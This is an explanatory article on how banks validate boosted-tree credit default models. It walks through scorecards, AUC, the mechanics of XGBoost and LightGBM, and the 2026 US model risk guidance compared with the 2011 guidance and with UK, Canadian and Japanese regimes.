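# Validating boosted-tree credit models in banks: model risk guidance and the demand for explanations

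## Credit models, the staff who check them, and how boosted trees work

A boosted-tree credit model estimates the chance that a borrower will default by adding up the outputs of many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors that the earlier trees left. Large banks build these models with software libraries such as XGBoost and LightGBM. Some use them alongside the traditional scorecard, a simpler model with one readable weight for each fact about a borrower, and others use them instead of it. A faulty model can lead a bank to make thousands of bad loans, so staff who did not build it normally test it before the lending business uses it. Bankers call this model validation, and government supervisors look at how well banks do it.

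In the United States, those supervisors are the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which oversees national banks, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). On 17 April 2026, the three agencies issued new guidance on model risk, the danger of financial harm from decisions based on a model's output. The OCC's accompanying bulletin, *Model Risk Management* (2026), withdrew both the 2011 guidance that banks had followed until then and a 1997 text on examining credit scoring models.

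### What a bank does with a probability of default

The probability of default (PD) is the estimated chance that a borrower will fail to repay within a set period, often a year. The bank chooses the period and defines what counts as failing to repay. According to the OCC's *Credit Card Lending* (2021), an examiner handbook that predates the new guidance, card lenders usually treat an account as "bad" once it is more than 60 or 90 days overdue, and their models look six months to two years ahead. Two models that use different definitions or periods can therefore give the same borrower different PDs without either being wrong.

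The most familiar use is the lending decision. According to the OCC, most large consumer lenders automatically approve applicants with high scores and reject those with low ones, and send borderline cases to a human underwriter. The same estimate helps set the interest rate and the opening credit limit. Once the account is open, the bank scores it again from the customer's payment record and uses the new score to raise or cut the limit or to decide whom the collections department should call first.

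Banks also use PDs in their accounts, to calculate the money they must set aside for expected loan losses (called provisions, or in the US the allowance for credit losses). One common method multiplies the PD by the share of the balance the bank would lose after a default and by the balance owed at the time of default. With a PD of 5%, a loss share of 80% and a balance of $4,000, the expected loss is $160. Some banks, with their supervisors' permission, also use their own PD estimates in the formula that sets how much capital they must hold against losses worse than expected. A model used this way is called a capital model, and the international Basel rules call the method the internal ratings-based (IRB) approach.

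A model that only ranks applicants correctly can still be quite useful for approving loans. Calculating provisions and capital also requires accurate PDs, because a bank that estimates a PD of 3% when the true value is 6% sets aside half as much money as it should.

### Who builds the model and who checks it

The developer chooses the historical loans to learn from, the definition of default, the input variables and the statistical method, then fits the model and tests it. Choosing the loans is difficult, for example, because a bank knows whether approved applicants repaid but not whether rejected applicants would have. A model fitted only to approved accounts tends to underestimate the risk of applicants who resemble the rejected ones. The OCC therefore considers it sound practice to use data on rejected applications when developing underwriting models.

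The validator is an employee or contractor, independent of the developers, who tests the model and recommends whether to approve it. Supervisors want a critical review at this stage, which they call "effective challenge". The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (April 2026) calls for reviewers with enough expertise to criticise the model, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing in the organisation to get the model changed. A junior analyst who finds a serious flaw but cannot get anyone to act on it lacks that standing.

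Internal auditors judge whether the bank's system for managing models is rigorous and whether staff follow its policies; they generally do not repeat the validators' tests. Examiners work for an outside supervisor and review how the bank manages its models. They concentrate on oversight, controls and the validation work the bank has already done, according to the FDIC's *Scoring and Modeling* (2024), a manual chapter whose text dates from 2007. Under the same chapter, they should expect managers to understand their scoring models thoroughly, compare actual with expected performance, and act when a model deteriorates. A model therefore has to make sense to several groups of people, most of whom did not help build it.

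### The scorecard

The FDIC explains that in a scorecard for loan applications, the lender gives points for facts such as length of employment, income, and whether the applicant rents or owns a home, then adds them up to get the score. The points usually come from a logistic regression, a statistical method that predicts a yes-or-no outcome by adding up weights on the log-odds scale.

Odds compare the chance that something happens with the chance that it does not. A PD of 4.7% corresponds to odds of 0.047 to 0.953, or roughly one default for every twenty repayments, and the natural logarithm of those odds is −3.0. For a PD written as $p$ and log-odds written as $s$:

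$$s = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s}}$$

A PD of 50% has log-odds of zero, and lower PDs have negative log-odds. The scale is convenient because a model can add any number to the log-odds and the resulting PD will still lie between 0 and 100%.

An invented scorecard with four characteristics has a starting value of −3.5, the log-odds of default for a borrower whose weights are all zero (a PD of 2.9%).

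| Characteristic | Band | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Share of card limits in use | under 30% | 0 |
| | 30% to 80% | +0.4 |
| | over 80% | +0.9 |
| Missed payments in two years | none | 0 |
| | one | +0.7 |
| | two or more | +1.3 |
| Length of credit history | under 3 years | +0.3 |
| | 3 to 10 years | 0 |
| | over 10 years | −0.4 |
| Debt payments as a share of income | under 35% | 0 |
| | 35% or more | +0.3 |

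An applicant uses 85% of the available card limits, has missed no payments, has a twelve-year credit history and spends 40% of income on debts. The log-odds are −3.5 + 0.9 + 0 − 0.4 + 0.3 = −2.7, which is a PD of 6.3%. Anyone can redo this sum on paper. Each weight also has the same effect on the odds for every borrower. For example, using more than 80% of one's limits multiplies the odds of default by $e^{0.9}$, about two and a half, compared with using under 30%. The effect on the PD depends on the borrower's starting PD. The same +0.9 raises a PD of 2.9% to 6.9%, and a PD of 20% to 38%.

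Lenders rarely report scores as log-odds. They flip the sign, so that a higher score means less risk, then rescale the result and round it to whole numbers. If a lender sets the scale so that 20 more points halve the odds of default, the weight of +0.9 becomes a deduction of 26 points.

Fixed weights also can't reflect that heavy card use may mean something different for a customer with a long clean record than for someone who opened a first account last year. Developers address this by splitting customers into groups and building a scorecard for each. The OCC gives the example of a card lender with seven scorecards, one for applicants with little credit history, three for people with past delinquencies, and three for those who have paid on time. Someone has to choose the groups, and the choice affects how well the system works a good deal.

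### Measuring how well a model ranks borrowers

The usual measure of how well a model ranks borrowers is the AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that the model rates a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen non-defaulter. A model that guesses gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1.

Suppose two borrowers defaulted, with predicted PDs of 9% and 4%, and three repaid, with predicted PDs of 2%, 3% and 6%. There are six ways to pair a defaulter with a non-defaulter. The 9% borrower ranks above all three who repaid, and the 4% borrower ranks above two of them, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. Doubling every PD would leave the order and the AUC unchanged, although the bank would then expect twice as many defaults. The AUC does not measure whether the PDs are at the right level, so anyone relying on a PD for provisions needs a separate check for that.

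### Gradient boosting, step by step

A decision tree sorts borrowers with a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether they use more than 80% of their card limits. Each borrower ends in one of the final groups, called leaves, and everyone in a leaf gets the same number. For credit risk, that number raises or lowers the log-odds. One small tree makes a poor model, so boosting adds trees in sequence to build a good one.

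Take 1,000 past borrowers, 47 of whom defaulted. The procedure starts from the base rate: every borrower gets a PD of 4.7%, or log-odds of −3.0. (XGBoost has estimated this starting value from the training data since version 2.0, as its developers explain in XGBoost's *Intercept*; a user can also fix it by hand.)

The next step is to compute each borrower's error, which is the actual outcome (1 for default, 0 for repayment) minus the predicted PD. The predicted PD is 0.047 for every borrower, so each of the 47 defaulters has an error of +0.953 and everyone who repaid has an error of −0.047.

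The algorithm then looks for a question that separates the large positive errors from the rest. Suppose that 200 of the borrowers use more than 80% of their limits, and 23 of them defaulted. The base rate predicts about 9.5 defaults in this group, so there were 13.5 more than predicted. The other 800 borrowers had 24 defaults, 14 fewer than predicted. A tree with this single question has two leaves, one assigning a positive number to the heavy users and the other a negative number to everyone else.

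The algorithm adds only a fraction of each leaf's number to the running total. With a fraction of 0.3, the heavy users' log-odds rise by 0.40 to −2.60, and everyone else's fall by 0.11. The heavy users now have a PD of 6.9%, so the model predicts about 14 defaults among them, compared with the 23 that occurred. The remaining gap is deliberate, because later trees may show that the excess belongs mostly to heavy users with some other trait. The algorithm recomputes all the errors from the new PDs, fits a second tree to them, adds a fraction of that tree's numbers, and continues for as many rounds as the developer allows.

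### The formula and the penalty on complexity

Chen and Guestrin, in *XGBoost* (2016), write the finished model as a sum over $K$ trees:

$$\hat{y}_i = \sum_{k=1}^{K} f_k(x_i)$$

Here $x_i$ holds the facts about borrower $i$, $f_k(x_i)$ is the number in the leaf where tree $k$ puts that borrower, and $\hat{y}_i$ is the total, which in a default model is the log-odds (with the base rate included). Training tries to make the following quantity small:

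$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_i l(\hat{y}_i, y_i) + \sum_k \Omega(f_k), \qquad \Omega(f) = \gamma T + \tfrac{1}{2}\lambda \sum_{j=1}^{T} w_j^2$$

The function $l$ measures how badly the prediction misses the outcome $y_i$. For default models it is normally the logistic loss, which logistic regression also minimises. The term $\Omega$ penalises complexity by adding $\gamma$ for each of a tree's $T$ leaves, plus an amount that grows with the square of the leaf numbers $w_j$. This penalty, called regularisation, is meant to stop the model from fitting chance patterns in the training data that will not recur among new borrowers.

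No computer could try every possible set of trees, so XGBoost adds one tree at a time and approximates the loss by a quadratic curve around the current prediction. The curve needs two numbers per borrower, a slope $g_i$ and a curvature $h_i$. With the logistic loss these are $g_i = p_i - y_i$, the error with its sign reversed, and $h_i = p_i(1-p_i)$. Write $G$ and $H$ for their sums over the borrowers in a leaf. The best number for that leaf is then

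$$w^* = -\frac{G}{H+\lambda}$$

For the 200 heavy card users, $-G$ is the 13.5 excess defaults and $H$ is 9.0. With $\lambda = 1$ the leaf number is 1.35, and multiplying it by 0.3 gives the 0.40 above. The penalty matters far more in small leaves. A leaf of ten borrowers with one default would get a leaf number of 1.16 without the penalty and 0.36 with it, which seems reasonably cautious about a single default.

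The same sums decide where to split. Give any group of borrowers the score $S = G^2/(H+\lambda)$, which is large when the errors in the group mostly point the same way. A question is useful if the two groups it creates score more between them than the group they came from, by enough to cover the charge for one more leaf:

$$\text{Gain} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(S_{\text{yes}} + S_{\text{no}} - S_{\text{before}}\right) - \gamma$$

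In its basic form, the algorithm computes the gain for every variable and every possible cut-off, then picks the split with the largest gain. The card-use question has a gain of about 11.7 before subtracting the penalty $\gamma$. XGBoost's *Introduction to Boosted Trees* points out that if the largest gain is below zero after this subtraction, the branch is not worth adding.

Chen and Guestrin describe two further guards against overfitting. One is shrinkage, the fraction already used in the example, and the other is letting the algorithm consider only a random selection of the variables. Their algorithm also handles missing data, which is common in credit files. At each split it tries sending the borrowers with no recorded value left and then right, and keeps the direction that lowers the loss more.

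LightGBM follows the same scheme but always splits the leaf that reduces the loss most. Most tree software splits a whole level before going deeper. According to LightGBM's *Features*, splitting by leaf gives a lower loss for the same number of leaves but can overfit small datasets. *LightGBM* (Ke, Meng and colleagues, 2017) took that idea from earlier work and added ways to skip many well-predicted examples and merge sparse variables, which made training up to twenty times faster at almost the same accuracy.

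### One applicant, scored by three trees

The applicant from the scorecard, who uses 85% of their card limits and has a twelve-year credit history, has also applied for credit three times in the past six months. A boosted model with three trees might score the application like this, with shrinkage already applied.

| Step | Leaf the applicant reaches | Adds | Log-odds | PD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
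| Base rate | | | −3.00 | 4.7% |
| Tree 1 | over 80% of limits in use | +0.40 | −2.60 | 6.9% |
| Tree 2 | history over 10 years, debt payments under half of income | −0.10 | −2.70 | 6.3% |
| Tree 3 | over 60% of limits in use and at least two recent applications | +0.25 | −2.45 | 7.9% |

The arithmetic is as simple as the scorecard's. However, card use appears in two of the trees, and in the third tree it counts only together with recent applications for credit. The split search found that effect in the data, so no developer had to set up a separate group of customers.

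Real models are much larger. In *CredWise*, an academic prototype, Tiwari (2026) trained XGBoost on 1.1 million loans made through the US online lender Lending Club between 2007 and 2016. The model has 18 input variables, including income, loan purpose, recent delinquencies and credit utilisation. Tiwari used the 2017 loans to decide when to stop adding trees, and performance on them peaked at round 187. On the 2018 loans, which were not used in training, the AUC was 0.71. The inputs include the interest rate and risk grade that Lending Club had already given each loan, so the AUC partly reflects the lender's own judgement.

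The trees' raw PDs were badly off because Tiwari had given defaulters extra weight in training, a common practice when defaults are scarce, which inflates predicted risk. The average gap between predicted and actual default rates on the 2018 loans was 0.29 before Tiwari rescaled the PDs and 0.06 afterwards. The rescaling used a smooth curve fitted to the model's output, which kept borrowers in the same order. The AUC depends only on that order, so a validator looking only at the AUC would have missed the problem.

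By 2021 the OCC had noted that some banks were using gradient boosting for credit scoring. These models appeal to banks because they detect nonlinear relationships and interactions between variables that a developer would otherwise have to find by hand, and because they often rank borrowers somewhat better than a scorecard does.

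## What the supervisory guidance says about model risk

In the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2, three US supervisory agencies expect a bank to check a model more thoroughly when more could go wrong with it and when the bank relies on it more heavily. A boosted-tree credit model usually rates high on both counts.

### Model risk and its parts

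The 2026 definition of model risk covers only financial harm. The 2011 definition, from the Federal Reserve and the OCC, covered bad consequences of any kind, including damage to a bank's reputation. The Federal Reserve dropped reputational risk from its examinations in June 2025, according to a note now printed on *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), its cover letter to the old text.

Inherent risk comes from a model's assumptions, its complexity, the quality of its inputs and the gaps in its data. It rises with complexity and with the number and importance of the assumptions. Boosted trees have high inherent risk; Tiwari's model, for example, was trained for 187 rounds and produced inflated PDs.

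Exposure is how much the model's output matters to the bank's business decisions. A bank can often express it in money, for example as the size of the portfolio the model affects. Purpose is a judgement about what the model is for, and the agencies generally regard models that help a bank meet regulatory requirements or manage its financial risks as riskier than others. Exposure and purpose together determine materiality. The bank then judges the overall model risk by considering inherent risk in light of materiality. The agencies give no formula for this step and no dollar threshold for materiality, so two banks can reach different answers about similar models.

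Risk can also build up across models. If the models for card approvals, credit limits and provisions all use the same credit bureau field, an error in that field damages all three. The agencies therefore consider it sound practice to assess model risk in aggregate as well as model by model.

### One boosted tree in two uses, and a spreadsheet

Suppose a bank with $10 billion of card balances uses a boosted tree to approve applicants. Inherent risk is high for the reasons above. Exposure is also high, because the bank uses the model to choose who joins this portfolio, and the model's purpose is to manage credit risk. The agencies want more comprehensive and rigorous oversight for a model like this. If the bank also used the model's PDs to set provisions, and they averaged 3% when the true default rate was 6%, the provisions would be $240 million too small, assuming the bank loses 80% of the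 balance when a borrower defaults.

Suppose the marketing department uses a copy of the same model only to choose which depositors receive a leaflet about the card. Anyone who replies still goes through the normal approval process. The trees are identical, so inherent risk has hardly changed, although the model may rank depositors less well than the applicants it learned from. But a bad score now leads only to a wasted leaflet or a missed customer, so the bank could reasonably deem this use immaterial. The agencies accept that managing the risk may then consist of identifying the model, monitoring its performance, and watching for conditions under which it could become material.

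Without those conditions, a manager under pressure to grow might start automatically approving people who scored well enough to get a leaflet. The bank would then have a second approval model that nobody had validated for that purpose. The agencies warn that even a fundamentally sound model can carry high risk if the bank misapplies it.

The 2026 guidance excludes simple arithmetic from its definition of a model, along with rule-based software that has no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it. A spreadsheet that adds up the month's card balances is therefore not a model. A wrong cell range in a spreadsheet that feeds the accounts could still cost a bank more than a poor marketing model, but ordinary financial controls have to catch that error because model validation does not cover the spreadsheet.

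A scorecard is harder to classify, but the sensible reading is that it is still a model. It also produces its score by simple addition and would fit easily in a spreadsheet. However, its weights come from a logistic regression, which rests on statistical theory, and the agencies apply the guidance to "traditional statistical and quantitative models". A bank could try to argue that a ten-row scorecard is not "complex", a word the agencies added to the definition in 2026 without defining it, but it could not seriously argue this about a sum of several hundred trees.

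### Effective challenge and the three parts of validation

The agencies want models to face effective challenge from development through monitoring. This requires expertise, independence and standing, which the Federal Reserve and the OCC called competence, incentives and influence in 2011 and explained at more length. They warned that a model's users tend to be weak challengers because they are less likely to question a result that benefits them. A card manager whose bonus depends on new accounts, for example, will complain about a model that rejects too many applicants but may keep quiet about one that approves too many. The two agencies also said that a practical sign of influence is whether the bank has changed its models as a result of validation.

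Expertise may be the hardest condition to meet for a boosted tree. A validator who has spent a career on logistic regression can go through a scorecard's weights line by line, but may not know to ask which way the training software sent borrowers with missing data, or whether the developers rescaled the PDs after giving defaulters extra weight.

The agencies divide validation into three components:

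- **Conceptual soundness.** The validator assesses the model's design, assumptions, data and construction, and the tests that the developers ran. Interpretability measures are one of the tools the agencies mention for this.
- **Outcomes analysis.** The validator compares the model's output with what later happened. For a card model, this means setting the predicted PDs against the defaults of the following year. If the gap stays outside the limits that the bank has set, the bank may need to adjust the model or rebuild it.
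- **Ongoing monitoring.** The bank checks whether the model still performs as expected when products, customers, data or markets change, for instance after it starts offering the card to students.

### What changed between 2011 and 2026

The 2011 guidance is 21 pages long and the 2026 guidance is 12. The newer guidance keeps most of the ideas and mostly cuts instructions on how to carry them out.

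| Point | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Banks concerned | All banks under the issuing agencies, in proportion to their size and use of models | Most relevant above $30 billion in total assets |
| What counts as a model | Any quantitative method that applies statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories | Only complex methods; "mathematical" dropped; simple arithmetic excluded |
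| AI | No mention | Generative and agentic AI excluded; other AI covered |
| Independence of validators | No stake in the result; pay and reporting lines should support objectivity | Enough independence to stay objective; rigour counts for more than organisational structure |
| Use before validation | Where a lack of data or another limitation prevents validation, with other controls to compensate | Also in cases such as an urgent business need, with extra attention to limits and controls |
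| Repeat review | At least once a year for every model | No fixed interval |
| Board of directors | The board or its delegates approve policies and review them annually | No specific duties |

The guidance may still be relevant to a bank below the $30 billion line if it has many or complex models, or if its business goes beyond traditional community banking. A $5 billion bank that uses a boosted tree to approve every online loan could well be such a bank. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the two texts, gives $1 billion as the earlier threshold, but the 2011 document does not include that figure. The FDIC introduced it when it adopted the guidance in 2017.

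Orrick also lists technical instructions that are no longer in the guidance. The 2011 guidance called on banks to verify the code that runs a model, to test an adjusted model alongside the original, and to study cases where staff overrode the model's output, since frequent overrides often mean that the model needs revision. A good validator would still want to do all of this for a boosted tree, but can no longer cite a US text that explicitly calls for it.

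The agencies also withdrew several related documents. Along with the general standard, the OCC rescinded its 1997 bulletin on credit scoring models and the "Model Risk Management" booklet of the Comptroller's Handbook, the manual its examiners use. Its list of bulletins up to 2 December 2026 includes new editions of several other handbook booklets but no replacement for either document.

In a footnote, the agencies excluded generative AI, which produces text, images or code, and agentic AI, which takes actions towards a goal with some autonomy, because both are "novel and rapidly evolving". The same footnote confirms that the guidance applies to "non-generative, non-agentic AI models". That includes a boosted-tree model that estimates a PD from 18 facts about a borrower, since it does not generate content or take actions. According to Law360's *OCC Says AI Presents A Double-Edged Sword To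 Banks*, Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's Vice Chair for Supervision, told a regulators' roundtable on 1 May 2026 that the guidance applies narrowly to traditional models and basic AI applications.

### Legal force

The agencies state that the guidance sets no enforceable standards and that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism". The FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) states that non-compliance "alone" will not bring criticism. The added word makes the position clearer, because the agencies keep the right, in a footnote to the guidance, to act against violations of law and against unsafe or unsound practices that stem from poor management of model risk.

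The same footnote cites rules in which the agencies had already promised, in 2021, not to criticise banks for failing to follow guidance. The 2011 guidance was therefore formally no more binding in its last five years than the new text is now, but many banks treated it as mandatory. In 2025 the OCC clarified for community banks that the guidance did not require them to validate their models every year.

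In August 2026, the OCC and the FDIC also narrowed the grounds on which examiners can act. A practice is now unsafe or unsound only if it is contrary to generally accepted standards of prudent operation and either has materially harmed the bank's finances or, if it continues, is likely to do so or to present a material risk of loss to the deposit insurance fund, according to the OCC's *Unsafe or Unsound Practices and Matters Requiring Attention* (2026). The bar is a little lower for a "matter requiring attention" (MRA), a formal finding that examiners expect the bank to fix. For an MRA, it is enough that the practice could reasonably be expected to cause such harm. The rule took effect on 2 November, according to the law firm Orrick's *OCC and FDIC finalize uniform standards for matters requiring attention* (2026). The Federal Reserve did not join the rule but adopted comparable standards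 through guidance, according to the law firm Crowell's *OCC and FDIC Redefine "Unsafe or Unsound Practices"* (2026).

Most bankers would consider it imprudent never to validate a card-approval tree, but imprudence alone no longer gives an OCC examiner grounds for a matter requiring attention (MRA). The examiner must also show that the lapse has caused material financial harm or could reasonably be expected to. A $240 million shortfall in provisions would probably be enough at a bank that earns $500 million a year, but might not be at one that earns $20 billion. The rule partly offsets this difference by lowering the threshold for material harm as the risk from a bank's size, complexity and activities rises. Failing to validate a marketing model would probably bring no more than a "supervisory observation", an informal comment that leaves any action to the bank.

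Supervisors can also act on breaches of law, and they can issue an MRA for one without proving financial harm. In 2011 the agencies noted that the US capital rules for banks using their own risk estimates explicitly required validation. A bank that breaks such a rule cannot defend itself by arguing that the guidance is voluntary.

### Flexibility or a lost standard

Banks had complained for years that examiners applied the old guidance more rigidly than intended. Orrick describes the revision as a response to that feedback and suggests that banks revisit fixed validation cycles, structural independence requirements and long audit checklists. A bank that no longer has to review every minor model once a year can move validators to more important ones, such as the model behind its card portfolio.

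Some commenters on the August rule worried about losing early warnings, arguing that weak policies and procedures are leading indicators of financial trouble. The OCC and FDIC replied in *Unsafe or Unsound Practices, Matters Requiring Attention* (2026) that these commenters had not demonstrated the link and that the agencies' supervisory experience did not support it.

For credit models, I think the critics have the better of this exchange.

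Defaults take a year or more to show up, so a bank can make many bad loans before the losses reveal a faulty model. The Federal Reserve and the OCC warned in 2011 that a bank could make costly decisions before a credit model's deterioration became apparent. The new MRA standard lets examiners act on harm that has not happened yet, but they need evidence of the model's weaknesses to do so. Much of that evidence comes from the validation work and paperwork that the agencies now rank below financial risk.

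Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee has asked regulators to scrap the new limits on supervisory criticism, though her concern was the wider risks from AI. The American Banker opinion piece *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* also focuses on AI, specifically agentic AI, which bankers must now work out for themselves. Patrick Harker (2026), a former president of the Philadelphia Fed, is less worried. He argues in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* that examiners already have some of the tools they need.

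The main loss for validators of boosted-tree models is leverage inside the bank. Under the 2011 guidance, a validator could cite its instruction to reject a model whose deficiencies were too severe to fix. The 2026 guidance has no such instruction, so a validator who wants to stop a profitable model now depends more on the bank's own policy and on managers willing to enforce it.

### The "Super Intelligence" framework and the missing request for information

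The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), issued on 4 November, gives examiners a framework for evaluating how banks use AI. The title is the federal government's new name for AI in general, following an executive order, and the OCC defines it by reference to the existing legal definition of AI. The framework lists credit decisions among the relevant uses, so at first sight it appears to cover boosted-tree credit models.

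The OCC says in its first footnote that its model risk guidance already covers AI that is neither generative nor agentic, so the new framework is "more applicable" to the generative and agentic systems that the guidance leaves out. Much of the framework would also fit a PD model poorly, because it deals with what an agent has permission to do, when a person must approve its actions, and how the bank can stop it and recover. The OCC suggests classifying risk by the consequences of failure, the degree of human oversight and how much agency the bank has handed over, more than by technical sophistication. In its example, a simple rule-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with internal drafts.

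Both regimes could still apply to one lending process if a bank feeds the PD from a boosted tree to an agent that requests documents from the applicant and opens the account. By the OCC's reasoning, the PD model would stay under the 2026 guidance, and examiners would review the agent under the new framework. The framework sets no new expectations for banks, as Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) points out, but it indicates what examiners may ask about. PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026) reports that examiners had already begun to raise AI in routine examinations by June.

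In April the agencies also promised to issue "in the near future" a request for information, a formal call for public comment, on model risk management and banks' use of AI. It was still planned in mid-May, when Orrick (2026) summarised an OCC risk report. The OCC's bulletins up to 2 December 2026 include no such request, and since the three agencies planned it together, they had very probably not issued it by then.

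### The UK, Canada and Japan

Large banks often answer to supervisors in several countries, some of which cover more in their guidance than the US agencies now do. In the UK, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, published its supervisory statement SS1/23 in May 2023. It took effect a year later for banks permitted to use their own models in setting capital. The statement's five principles cover identifying and classifying models, governance, development and use, independent validation, and measures to limit the remaining risk. The PRA also expects each bank to make a named senior manager accountable for the whole framework.

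Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI) published its final Guideline E-23 in September 2025, and it takes effect on 1 May 2027. It will apply to all federally regulated financial institutions, including insurers. OSFI's definition of a model includes AI and machine learning methods, whereas the US agencies have excluded some AI. Japan's Financial Services Agency issued eight principles for model risk management in November 2021 for the country's systemically important banks.

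A US banking group whose UK subsidiary falls under SS1/23 has to meet the British principles there, including independent validation, even if the group has relaxed its policy at home. Some groups may find it simpler to apply one strict policy to a boosted tree they use in both countries.

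## Conceptual soundness, and why a boosted tree is hard to assess for it

A model is conceptually sound if its design, assumptions and data make sense for its purpose. Validators can judge this before any borrower has defaulted, and a good test score is not enough to establish it. The Federal Reserve includes the developers' judgement calls among the things to assess and document. For a scorecard, much of this work is reading a table of weights and asking whether each one makes sense, but a boosted tree has no such table.

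### Good predictions for a bad reason

Suppose a bank's staff review the accounts of its 10,000 card customers by hand and flag the ones that worry them. They flag 400 accounts, of which 120 default (30%). Of the other 9,600 customers, 192 default (2%). A model with this flag as its only input would have an AUC of 0.68, which is fairly good for a single yes-or-no variable.

The bank then decides that the model is good enough to replace the reviewers. Nobody sets flags any more, so the model gives every customer a PD of 2%. It can no longer rank customers, and it predicts 200 defaults where 312 occur. Tests on past data could not have revealed the problem, because the reviewers were still setting flags when the bank collected the data. A validator could have found it quickly by asking where the flag came from. The same question applies to the interest rate and risk grade in Tiwari's Lending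 Club model, since a lender could not use that model to replace the process that produces the grades.

Past lending decisions also determine which borrowers are in the data. *Equalizing Credit Opportunity in Algorithms* (2022), a paper on US fair lending rules, cites research suggesting that a lender's past bias against a group can, under certain conditions, produce a model that favours the group too much. This could happen if the lender approved only the group's strongest applicants, because their repayment record would make the whole group look safer than it is.

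A model with a high AUC can also be wrong about individual applicants. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) tested a boosted model on applicants whose true risk was known. The model ranked them almost as well as their true risk did, with an AUC of 0.863 to 0.869 compared with 0.865 to 0.870. Yet in the riskiest tenth of applicants, its log-odds were typically off by 0.33 to 0.40. An error of 0.40 would turn a true PD of 20% into an estimate of about 14% or 27%.

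The AUC also counts ranking mistakes that don't affect the lender's decisions. *One Curve, Different Weights* (2026) gives an example with ten applicants in which the AUC is higher for a model that ranks well near the bottom of the list than for one that is better at picking the three applicants the lender will approve.

### A validator's checks on a scorecard

The usual checks on a scorecard go through it weight by weight. All of them run into trouble with a boosted tree.

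| Check | On a scorecard | On a boosted tree |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for each variable | The developer explains every characteristic and band | The developer can explain the list of inputs, but the software chose the cut-offs and combinations |
| Sign and size of each weight | The validator reads them from the table | A variable has no single weight, and its effect can differ from one borrower to the next |
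| Statistical significance | Each weight has a standard error | The standard software gives no standard errors for leaves or variables |
| Stability of weights | The validator refits the model on other years and compares the weights | The trees from two fits do not correspond to each other |
| Overlapping variables | Odd weights reveal them, and the developer drops one | Predictions usually look normal, and the model divides its reliance between the variables more or less arbitrarily |

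The significance check tests whether a weight could be due to chance. Suppose the weight of +0.9 for heavy card use has a standard error of 0.15. The 95% confidence interval then runs from about 0.6 to 1.2, so the effect is almost certainly real. If the weight of +0.7 for one missed payment had a standard error of 0.5, the interval would run from −0.3 to 1.7, which includes zero, and the validator might ask the developer to merge that band with another.

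In boosting, the search compares thousands of candidate splits and keeps the one with the largest gain. Some useless splits will look good by chance. If 100 independent candidates had no real effect, about five would still pass a 5% significance test, and the search would pick the strongest of them. The penalty $\gamma$ on each extra leaf screens out some of these splits, but the developer sets its size, and it does not correspond to any level of statistical confidence. Scorecards have a milder version of the same problem when software selects their variables.

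Stability is also hard to check in a boosted model. If a bank refits a scorecard on the loans of three successive years, the validator can compare the weights. Weights for card use of 0.85, 0.92 and 0.88 are little cause for concern, but a weight for debt payments that goes from 0.30 to 0.05 to −0.10 needs an explanation. Each tree in a boosted model corrects the errors left by the trees before it, so a different question in tree 3 can change every later tree.

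Cavus (2026), in *Decomposing Observational Multiplicity in Decision Trees*, measured how unstable single trees are on credit data. A tree's prediction for a borrower can change because chance alters the default rate in a leaf or because chance leads the software to choose different splits. On some datasets, changes in the splits caused more than 15 times as much variation as noise within the leaves. Boosting adds up many small trees and shrinks each one, which should smooth out part of this variation, so the ratio does not carry over directly to XGBoost. The result still suggests that a validator should not attach much importance to any single split in a tree.

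### 32,000 leaves

A tree of depth 6 applies up to six splits in sequence and can have 64 leaves. A model with 500 such trees can have 32,000 leaves, compared with perhaps 15 weights in a small scorecard. A validator who spent one minute on each of the 32,000 leaves would need 533 hours, or more than 13 working weeks.

Reading the trees would not help much either. Each applicant lands in 500 leaves, and the PD depends on the sum of their values. A leaf that adds 0.02 to the log-odds of default for long-standing customers looks wrong by itself but may only correct an earlier tree that subtracted too much. Each leaf can also depend on up to six variables, and with 18 inputs there are 18,564 possible sets of six.

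Some models are larger. *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (2025) trained LightGBM with up to 10,000 trees of at most 63 leaves each, stopping early if performance had not improved for 100 rounds.

### Interactions that nobody specified

The most useful property of boosted trees is that they find combinations of variables automatically, but this makes validation harder because nobody had to give a reason for the combinations.

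Suppose that one spring a bank ran a promotion with an electronics shop that sold a $1,200 phone on credit. The promotion attracted 300 customers with credit histories of less than a year, and 60 of them (20%) defaulted, compared with 6% of the bank's other new customers. A tree can isolate this group with three splits: credit history under one year, opening balance above $1,150, and opening balance below $1,250. The pattern is real, and it may improve the test score if the test data come from the same period. But the promotion is over, and a recent graduate who wants to transfer a balance of $1,200 now gets a PD close to 20%.

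To get the same effect in a scorecard, a developer would have to create a special band for new customers with balances between $1,150 and $1,250, and somebody would ask why the band was there.

### Risk that falls where it should rise

Lenders expect most credit variables to either raise or lower the risk of default as they increase. Koklev (2025), in *What's the Price of Monotonicity?*, gives the examples of debt relative to income, which should raise the risk, and credit scores, which should lower it. A boosted model can violate these expectations, often because it has learned from too few borrowers.

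Suppose a bank's customers default at a rate of 8% after one missed payment, 14% after two and 20% after three. The true rate after four is 25%, but the training data contain only 40 such customers and, by chance, only 5 of them (12.5%) defaulted. A result this low or lower would occur about once in 23 samples of this size, which is not very rare given how many small groups a large model can form.

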